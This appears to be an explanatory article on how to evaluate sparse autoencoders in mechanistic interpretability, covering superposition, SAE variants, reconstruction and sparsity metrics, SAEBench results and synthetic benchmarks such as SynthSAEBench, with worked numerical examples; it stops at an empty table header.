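# How to evaluate sparse autoencoders

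## What a sparse autoencoder is and why it is hard to grade

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as an apostrophe or a legal term. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. It descends from sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed mostly in the 1990s to describe images and other signals as sums of a few basic patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Less than a year later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*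 (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported an SAE with 16 million units trained on GPT-4. Training an SAE is now routine, but deciding whether it has worked is much harder because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token and every layer it computes a list of numbers, the activation, which is a vector in a space of d dimensions. Most SAE work concerns the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the residual stream after layer n as

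h(n) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(n) + MLP(n)]

Here h(0) is the starting vector for the token. The attention parts mainly move information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) parts transform the information at each token separately. In the smaller of Cunningham's two models, the residual stream has 512 dimensions.

Reading such a vector one coordinate at a time does not work well. In the residual stream, the coordinates have no special status, because you could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has quite different coordinates. Inside an MLP, the coordinates (the neurons) do have a special status, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

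The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

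Overlap between directions causes errors, which researchers call interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives an example in which two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, and measuring the activation along the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. A network can still work despite such errors as long as few features are present at once. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many more features with little interference than the plane does, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

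Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions even without superposition. There is also good evidence that some features are not single directions. An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, so it can at best approximate features that have several.

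### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. Each column of D is that latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The width of the SAE is the number of latents, normally several times d. In the basic version, training minimises

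loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … )

averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes activations towards zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. What researchers would really like to penalise is L0, the number of active latents, but a small change in the weights usually leaves that count as it was, so gradient descent gets no guidance from it. They also hold every decoder direction to length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its activations, double the decoder directions, and pay a smaller penalty for exactly the same reconstruction.

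A small example shows the parts at work. Take an SAE with three latents in a space of two dimensions, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Suppose that the first stands for "red" and the second for "triangle", and that the activation is x = (2.6, 0.8). Then

x = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0 × (0, 1)

Two latents are active, so L0 is 2 on this input. The reconstruction is exact and the L1 penalty is 3λ. Because the decoder directions overlap, measuring x along each one gives 2.6, 2.2 and 0.8 instead of the latent values 2, 1 and 0. The encoder therefore needs its own weights. With rows (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 1) and no offsets, it produces 2, 1 and −1.8, and ReLU turns the −1.8 into zero.

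Many papers use "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the SAE has learned, which causes much confusion. Here a feature is a property that the studied model itself represents, whether or not any SAE has found it, and a latent is a unit of an SAE. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished the two in their notation. They assumed that activations are sparse sums of unknown network features, and they wanted to learn a dictionary in which every network feature has a close counterpart. We need evidence to tell whether a given latent is such a counterpart.

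Researchers have since changed the basic design in several ways, largely because the L1 penalty makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. If the correct activation for a single latent is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, which is below a. The main variants differ as follows.

- The ReLU SAE is the version above, with ReLU and an L1 penalty.
- In a Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, one calculation decides whether a latent is active and another sets its strength, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first.
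- A TopK SAE, the kind that Gao and colleagues trained, keeps the k largest activations on each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE, the subject of *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies that budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, has a learned threshold for each latent, below which the activation becomes zero, and its training penalises L0 directly by way of an approximate gradient.
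- A Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, has a different loss: the first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger set that includes them, and so on, which favours general latents early in the order and specific ones later.

### Probes, ablation and F1

The linear probe is one of three tools that recur in nearly every evaluation. It is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adds an offset, and uses the result to decide whether a concept is present. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as sentences marked as positive or negative in tone. If the probe does well on new examples, the concept can be read from the activation, but the model may not use it.

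Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a latent. The experimenter sets the latent to zero and observes how the model's output changes. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a latent that is active on apostrophes. The main effect was to lower the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect of a latent that helps to predict "let's" and possessives. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, recommends changing only the chosen latent's contribution to x. If the experimenter instead replaces x with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the model also loses everything that the SAE failed to rebuild, and the measured effect includes that loss. A null result does not show that the latent is unused, because the model may carry the same information by a second route.

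Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a yes-or-no detector agrees with a set of labels. Suppose that a text of 1,000 tokens contains 100 apostrophes, and that a latent is active on 60 tokens, of which 50 are apostrophes. Its precision, the share of its detections that are right, is 50/60, or 0.83. Its recall, the share of apostrophes that it catches, is 50/100, or 0.50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

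F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.625

Plain accuracy would overstate how good this latent is, at 94%. A latent that is never active would still get 90% accuracy, but its F1 would be zero. SAE latents often have high precision but low recall. For example, Cunningham's apostrophe latent is active almost only on apostrophes, but it is inactive on many of them, and other latents are active on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

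### Why the training loss cannot settle the matter

Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, but users want latents that correspond to real concepts. These goals can conflict, even in the toy example. Adding a fourth latent that points along x, in the direction (0.956, 0.294), lets the SAE rebuild x exactly from that latent alone, with an activation of 2.72. L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty falls from 3λ to 2.72λ, so the SAE improves on both measures of sparsity. But it now represents x with a single "red triangle" latent instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition, and they list two related distortions: feature splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower latents, and feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers.

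The training loss is not a reliable grade for an SAE. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a latent for every possible activation, yet it would reveal nothing about the model. Real SAEs are far from that limit, but Bussmann and colleagues report that wider SAEs reach a lower training loss and still often do worse on practical tests. They also cite earlier work in which only a third of the latents in an SAE of doubled width represented new concepts. Using *SAEBench*, a suite of eight measures, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than other designs but separate concepts substantially better, so a researcher who chose by reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected them.

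A second problem is that several answers may fit equally well. The activation (2.6, 0.8) can also be written as 2.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), which is equally exact and has the same number of active latents, but involves no triangle. Mathematicians have shown that dictionary learning can recover the true directions when they are close enough to perpendicular to each other. Barez and colleagues think language models probably do not meet this condition, and report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents.

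Most machine-learning systems can be checked against correct answers, but there are none for a language model's features. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the field therefore ranks SAE designs by proxy measures and builds each new design on the last winner, so if the proxies are poor, the effort goes into changes that only look like progress. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The second would exclude anything a model has learned that people have not discovered. Elhage and colleagues preferred the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

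### Four claims that an evaluation may test

"This SAE is good" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim of recovery is that the latents match the model's own features. Because a feature belongs to the model, this requires evidence that the model's behaviour depends on a latent, as well as evidence that the latent tracks some concept in the text. The claim of understandability is that people can say what a latent responds to. A label based on a few strong examples is weak evidence for this. The evidence is much better if the label also predicts the latent's activity on unseen text, including near misses. The claim of separation is that different concepts have different latents, so that one can change or remove a concept without affecting its neighbours. The claim of usefulness is that the SAE helps with some task, which means little without a baseline, a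 simpler or rival method given the same task and data. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw similar distinctions, but they treat faithfulness to the model's actual computation as a separate claim, while this report includes it under recovery.

The "red triangle" latent shows how an SAE can pass on one claim and fail on another. The latent is easy to understand, and its label would predict its activity very well. But if the model represents colour and shape independently, the SAE has recovered neither feature, and ablating the latent can't remove the redness without also removing the triangle. The latent is still useful to someone who only wants to find red triangles.

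A direction can also be useful for controlling a model without recovering how the model normally reaches its answer. Lamsiyah's survey describes a case, due to Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit along one direction changed a model's answer as intended. The direction combined a part that was correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, creating a route the model had not been using.

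### Where answers can come from

Evaluators have found four substitutes for the missing list of features. One is constructed data. The experimenter invents the feature directions, decides when each is present, adds them up into artificial activations and trains an SAE on the result. Because the experimenter knows every feature exactly, it is possible to measure how well the SAE recovers the features. However, the artificial activations may not resemble those of a language model. The invented features also have no meaning, so constructed data can't be used for tests that depend on the meaning of words.

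Games with known rules are closer to the real case. A network trained on records of chess or Othello games learns its own internal representation, as a language model does. The rules determine where every piece is after every move, so an experimenter can easily compute thousands of exact labels. But these labels describe the board, and the network may not represent each fact about the board in the terms the experimenter chose.

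For language models, the usual substitute is human labels. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and checked whether any single latent could perform each one. The method takes little compute, but they acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. It gives an SAE no credit for a real feature that nobody thought to label, and may penalize it for lacking a concept that the model also lacks.

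The last substitute is success at a task, which requires no list of features. It measures something people want, but the result depends on the task as much as on the SAE. Lamsiyah's survey gives the example of latents that track a text's language. One group removed them to improve search across languages, where a document's language is a nuisance, while another strengthened such latents to make a model answer in a chosen language.

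## Setting up a fair comparison of sparsity and reconstruction

Most papers that propose a new SAE design support it with a graph that plots a measure of reconstruction quality against L0, with the new design's curve above the old one's. This comparison is the usual first test, though it doesn't show whether an SAE has found the model's features. The precautions that make it fair also apply to every other measure.

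### Matching everything except the design

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a new design beats TopK. An SAE's scores depend on the model, the layer, the training text, the length of training, the width and L0, as well as on the design. A fair comparison holds the first five equal and varies L0 over the same range for both designs:

1. Choose one language model and one layer. Train both kinds of SAE on activations from that layer, with the same width and the same text in the same order.
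2. Train each kind at several values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues advise covering the range from 20 to 200. For their own SAEs they aimed at 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640.
3. Measure every SAE on the same text, which should not be part of the training text. Leave out the same special tokens each time, such as the markers that open and close a document, because some SAEs never saw them in training.
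4. Plot each score against the L0 that the SAE actually reached, join the points for each design, and compare the curves at equal L0.

The last step matters because only some designs let the researcher set L0 directly. With TopK, L0 is k. With a sparsity penalty, the researcher has to adjust λ and measure the resulting L0, so two designs rarely have points at the same L0. Gao and colleagues therefore interpolated between neighbouring points on logarithmic axes.

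Comparing designs at a single point each can mislead. Suppose the new design explains 78% of the variance with an L0 of 80, and a TopK SAE explains 74% with an L0 of 40. The new design looks better, but it used twice as many active latents. If a TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 explains 80%, the ranking reverses. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many other measures also correlate strongly with L0. A lead that holds at six values of L0 is also less likely to be noise than a lead at one. If the curves cross, which design is better depends on the L0.

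Identical settings don't guarantee that both designs are equally well trained. In the first version of their benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than newer designs. After the team improved the training recipe for the ReLU SAEs, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The team suspects that the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents, which never activate. A comparison should therefore report the share of dead latents for each design. The team also cautions against comparing its SAEs directly with those published by other groups, because the training text, number of tokens and passage length differ.

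### Measuring reconstruction

Mean squared error (MSE) is the reconstruction term of the training loss, averaged over the test text:

MSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which varies between layers and models, so an MSE of 30 means little by itself. Explained variance corrects for this. It compares the SAE with a reconstruction that ignores the input and always returns the average activation, x̄:

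explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

If the SAE's MSE is 30 and a constant prediction has an MSE of 120, the SAE explains 75% of the variance and leaves 25% unexplained. Some papers report the 25% instead and call it the "fraction of variance unexplained" or "normalised" error.

Both measures treat errors of the same size alike, whether or not the model uses the information that the SAE has lost. An SAE could capture 95% of the variance and still miss a faint signal on which the next word depends. Loss recovered checks for this by running the model. The evaluator first records the model's normal cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. On a second run the evaluator replaces x with x̂ at the chosen layer and lets the later layers carry on from there. On a third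 run, x becomes a vector of zeros. With H(orig), H(SAE) and H(zero) for the three losses,

loss recovered = (H(SAE) − H(zero)) / (H(orig) − H(zero))

A score of 1 means that the substitution did no harm, and 0 means that it was as bad as deleting the activation. Suppose that the original loss is 2.4, the loss with zeros is 12.4, and the loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 2.6. Then

loss recovered = (2.6 − 12.4) / (2.4 − 12.4) = 0.98

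This is further from perfect than it sounds, because the model's loss has gone up by 0.2. The geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct next token has dropped by 18%, from about 0.091 to 0.074.

The score is high because zero ablation is a very weak reference point. Setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the earlier layers computed and gives the later layers an input unlike anything from training. In this example, the resulting loss is worse than that from guessing. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so it would "recover" 16% of the loss without using the text at all. The weak reference also makes the scores of good and mediocre SAEs hard to distinguish. An SAE that reduced the loss from 2.6 to 2.5 would halve the loss added by reconstruction, but its score would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99.

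Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula. But with the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They consider the compute figure the more natural measure, though calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that model family.

A simpler remedy is to report the rise in loss itself, 0.2 in the example. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this when they introduced JumpReLU SAEs, and also reported unexplained variance. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, does the same. The rise in loss is comparable only between SAEs at the same place in the model. In the Gemma collection it was consistently larger for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs, because an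 error in the residual stream corrupts the running total that all later layers depend on. More recently, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the rise in loss and the explained variance for each width, but only at target L0 values of 80 and 160, so each curve has just two points.

### A perfect score that explains nothing

Even a careful curve has the flaw that Gao and colleagues illustrated with their infinitely wide SAE, and a finite SAE can show it too. Suppose an SAE has one million latents, one for each activation in a text of one million tokens. Latent i has the decoder direction xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖, where xᵢ is the i-th activation. The encoder projects each activation onto these directions and keeps only the largest result. Each activation lines up best with its own direction, so exactly one latent is active, with strength ‖xᵢ‖, and the reconstruction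 is exact. L0 is 1, explained variance is 100% and loss recovered is 1.

No SAE could do better on the graph of sparsity against reconstruction, but this one is only a numbered list of activations. Two sentences about Paris would activate different latents, and the SAE would not show what the sentences have in common. New text would produce new activations, but with enough latents, one would always point in nearly the same direction as each of them.

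Perfect reconstruction without sparsity is just as uninformative. Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis as a baseline, which here amounts to rotating the coordinates of the activation space. It reconstructs activations perfectly because it keeps all of the roughly 2,300 components, but almost all of them are active on every token.

The thought experiment also shows why the two SAEs in a comparison need the same width. With an L0 of 1, saying which latent is active takes 12 bits at a width of 4,096 and 16 bits at a width of 65,536. The wider SAE can pass more information through the same L0, so Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare MSE across widths. Reconstruction can also be misleading at ordinary widths. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows on artificial data that when L0 is too low, an SAE with the wrong latents can reconstruct better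 than one with the right ones.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good curve is necessary but not sufficient, and they built SAEBench to provide other evidence. They trained over 200 SAEs on one middle layer from each of two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and cover seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, and p-anneal, a variant whose penalty shifts from L1 towards L0 during training. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

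The suite has eight measures. The times below are for a 16k SAE on Gemma-2-2B, using one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Setup is needed only once for a batch of SAEs.

| Measure | What it tests | Minutes per SAE | Set-up minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, with L0 | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a written label which texts activate a latent | 9 | 0 |
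| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a named concept | 3 | 15 |
| Feature absorption | How far other latents take over from the latent for a word's first letter | 26 | 33 |
| RAVEL | Whether one attribute of an entity can change without the others | 45 | 45 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a biased classifier | 6 | 22 |
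| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one class's latents harms only that class's probe | 2 | 5 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and spares other knowledge | 10 | 33 |

The current software package, *SAE Bench*, adds a second version of sparse probing with more datasets, which brings the total to 115 minutes per SAE, plus 177 minutes of set-up. Comparing two designs at six values of L0 therefore takes about 26 hours on one card, not counting training the SAEs.

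### Better curves did not mean better scores elsewhere

For 65k-width SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 below 100, the ranking on loss recovered was clear: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU, from best to worst. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the gaps closed, and only p-anneal and ReLU still scored lower.

Matryoshka SAEs were thus fifth out of seven on the curve, but for L0 between about 40 and 200 they were best, or close to best, on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues put the margin at 30 to 40% on absorption and SCR. Chanin later audited the suite and judged SCR and TPP unreliable, so the results on those two metrics count for less. The advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and the lead on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think a model this small may represent things like professions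 too weakly for the test to work.

The ReLU SAEs had the worst curve, and every other design also beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, so the curve was a good guide to their performance on those metrics. However, the 65k ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 got the best results of all on sparse probing with a single latent, which anyone who rejected them because of the curve would have missed.

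Reconstruction is still relevant, but these results make it a poor guide for choosing between designs that all reconstruct fairly well. The evidence for this comes largely from the Matryoshka SAEs, which were trained with a different goal. The other five newer designs were often hard to tell apart on the remaining measures, so a better curve brought little measurable improvement elsewhere in the suite. Even among these five, some rankings changed between measures. For instance, p-anneal consistently did better than Gated on absorption and worse on loss recovered.

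### How scores change with width and L0

Increasing the number of latents from 4k to 65k generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, which would mean that ablating a fixed number of latents removes less of a concept. A duller explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a wider SAE. The team tested this by varying the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500, and the decline persisted for most designs. (ReLU SAEs improved with width in this test, but from the lowest scores.)

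SAEs of every width were trained on the same amount of text, which might put the widest ones at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to finish training grows roughly as its width to the power 0.6, so an SAE 16 times as wide needs about five times as many tokens. More training would probably not fix absorption, though, because SAEBench found that absorption increased during training.

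The best L0 also depends on the measure:

- A low L0 tends to help automated interpretability.
- A high L0 helps reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP, and reduces absorption. RAVEL and TPP even favoured values above 400.
- Sparse probing and SCR often do best somewhere in between.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, though this may be low for some purposes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probing with a few latents worked best at an L0 of around 200 on both Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and they argue that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Since 200 is the top of the range that SAEBench recommends, it is worth training one or two SAEs with a higher L0 to see whether a score is still rising.

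### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues do not rank SAEs by an average of the eight measures, because the measures differ in scale and noise and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. A plain average of loss recovered and SCR, for example, would mostly reflect SCR. Halving the damage to the model in the earlier example raised loss recovered by only 0.01, whereas a 30% improvement on an SCR score of 0.3 raises the score by 0.09. Rescaling the measures would not solve the problem, because users want different things. Someone who plans to remove a single concept from a model may accept a slightly worse reconstruction for cleaner separation, but someone who wants to account for as much of the model's computation as possible may not.

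## Testing on synthetic data with known features

Sparsity and reconstruction cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features, but synthetic data can, because the experimenter has invented them.

The toy models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 already had invented features, but a small network learned how to arrange them in its two dimensions. Tests of SAEs usually leave the network out. The experimenter chooses the directions and builds the activations by simple addition:

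1. Choose the number of dimensions and the number of features, and give each feature a direction, usually a random vector of length 1.
2. For each artificial activation, decide at random which features are present, or "fire". Each feature has its own probability of firing.
3. Draw a strength for every feature that fires.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results.
5. Train the SAE on these sums alone. It never sees the directions or the list of features that fired.
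6. On fresh activations, compare the SAE's decoder directions with the true directions, and the activity of its latents with the true firings.

The "red triangle" activation from earlier could be one such sample. The SAE receives only the sum, (2.6, 0.8), while the experimenter knows the correct strengths are 2 and 1.

### SynthSAEBench

Most experiments of this kind have been small, some with fewer than ten features, and researchers usually build new data for each paper, which makes results hard to compare. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a standard data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and four complications that they expect in real models.

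- **Overlap.** The directions are random, apart from a short adjustment that pushes them away from each other. On average, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15 with it, ignoring the sign. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.
- **Unequal firing rates.** The most common feature fires on about 40% of activations and the rarest on about one in 2,000. On average, 34 features fire at once.
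- **Hierarchy.** 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only when its parent does, and only one child of a given parent can fire at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The child's strength rises and falls with the parent's. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.
- **Correlation.** For each activation, the generator draws one number per feature from a bell curve, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. For a firing rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64. If the numbers for two features are correlated, the features fire together more or less often than chance would predict, but their separate rates stay the same.

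The hierarchy would make children rarer than intended, so the generator selects them more often to compensate. If a child should fire on 2% of activations and its parent fires on 10%, the generator selects the child 20% of the time, then discards the cases where the parent is absent. A further correction accounts for competition between siblings.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features in the synthetic data, because they think SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

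### Comparing latents with the truth

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE has found the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then averages over the m pairs:

MCC = (1/m) × sum of |cosine(latent direction, feature direction)|

Here m is the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller.

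The one-to-one rule matters when latents duplicate each other. Suppose there are two features, A and B, and two latents. The first latent has a cosine of 0.95 with A and 0.1 with B, and the second has 0.9 with A and 0.2 with B. Matching each latent to its closest feature would pair both with A and give an average of 0.925, even though neither latent represents B. The best one-to-one pairing gives (0.95 + 0.2)/2 = 0.575.

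Uniqueness measures only duplication. It is the number of distinct features that are some latent's closest match, divided by the number of latents. In this example it is 1/2. MCC also has a floor above zero, because a random direction will slightly resemble some feature. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, untrained latents would score about 0.15.

Firing F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature, counts any activation above zero as a detection, and averages the F1 scores over all latents. Suppose that the feature "animal" fires on 100 test activations and its child "dog" fires on 20 of them. The "animal" latent is silent on those 20 and otherwise makes no mistakes. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8, so

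F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89

The direction of this latent may be exactly right, in which case it gets a perfect score under MCC. A feature is usually counted as recovered when some latent's cosine similarity with it exceeds a threshold. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the same gap in this criterion, because the latent may not be active when the feature occurs.

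Training for sparsity encourages this error, just as it favoured the single "red triangle" latent. Suppose that "animal" has strength 3 and "dog" has strength 4 whenever both fire, and that their directions are at right angles. Two correct latents would reconstruct the activation (3, 4) with strengths of 3 and 4. But a "dog" latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct it alone, with a strength of 5. This lowers the L1 penalty from 7λ to 5λ and leaves the "animal" latent silent, which is feature absorption. Firing F1 detects the absorption because the "animal" latent doesn't fire when it should, and MCC detects it because the "dog" latent has a cosine of 0.8 with the true "dog" direction.

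### Which designs do best

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts each. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects the latent that lines up best with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left, without using a separate encoder.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and firing F1 despite poor reconstruction, though they did worse at the lowest L0, where many of their latents were almost never active. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were in between and close to each other. The order was much the same with stronger correlations, lower firing rates or deeper trees, but plain ReLU SAEs had the best MCC when the strength of each feature varied a lot.

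The best SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an advantage, since they were trained with the true firings as labels and had a threshold tuned for each feature. But their score shows that the activations contain enough information to detect nearly every firing of these features, and that the SAEs do not extract all of it.

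The benchmark reproduces several things that researchers had already seen in language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs have better latents than their reconstruction would suggest.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents.
- Supervised probes detect concepts better than single latents do.
- Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

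Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that results on their data carry over to language models. That seems reasonable for comparisons between designs, but they knew all five patterns when they built the benchmark. The evidence would be more convincing if someone first saw a pattern in the synthetic data and then confirmed it in a language model. Their result for Matching Pursuit could be tested this way. When they reduced the number of dimensions, so that the feature directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance even though its MCC and F1 fell, while every other design explained less. They infer that Matching Pursuit's more flexible encoding exploits accidental overlaps between features.

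Chanin has also used the benchmark to test other measures, by checking whether scores such as sparse probing rise with the true quality of an SAE.

### A test that most designs failed

A second synthetic experiment gave much worse results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, with an average of 20 active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values. The paper measured how well each feature was recovered by its cosine similarity with the closest latent.

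In the first version, every feature had the same probability of firing. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The team suggests that its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

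In the second version, the firing rates ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Explained variance can be high even when recovery is this poor. With these firing rates, the most common tenth of the features account for about 63% of all firings, so an SAE that learned only those features would explain most of the variance. Rough approximations of the other features could explain a little more.

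### How much of the difficulty lies in the data

The results on SynthSAEBench look much better partly because the scoring is different. MCC there averages over the SAE's 4,096 latents, so the 12,288 features without a latent don't lower the score. An SAE with a perfect MCC of 1 would have recovered only a quarter of the features by Korznikov's method, which counts every feature.

Korznikov's features also overlap far more. In 100 dimensions, a feature has a cosine of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Measuring an activation along the direction of an inactive feature should give 0, but if every active feature has strength 1, overlap with the 20 active features adds a random error with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will then measure 1 or more by chance, twice the number of active features.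 In SynthSAEBench the standard deviation is about √(34/768) = 0.21, so an inactive feature would hardly ever measure that high.

Rare features add to the difficulty in Korznikov's second version. About half of its features fire less often than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench, so the SAE has few examples of them to learn from and is penalized little for missing them.

An easier test supports the view that the setting matters. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) used only 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs each recovered about 84% of them, even though recovery required a cosine similarity above 0.95.

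| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
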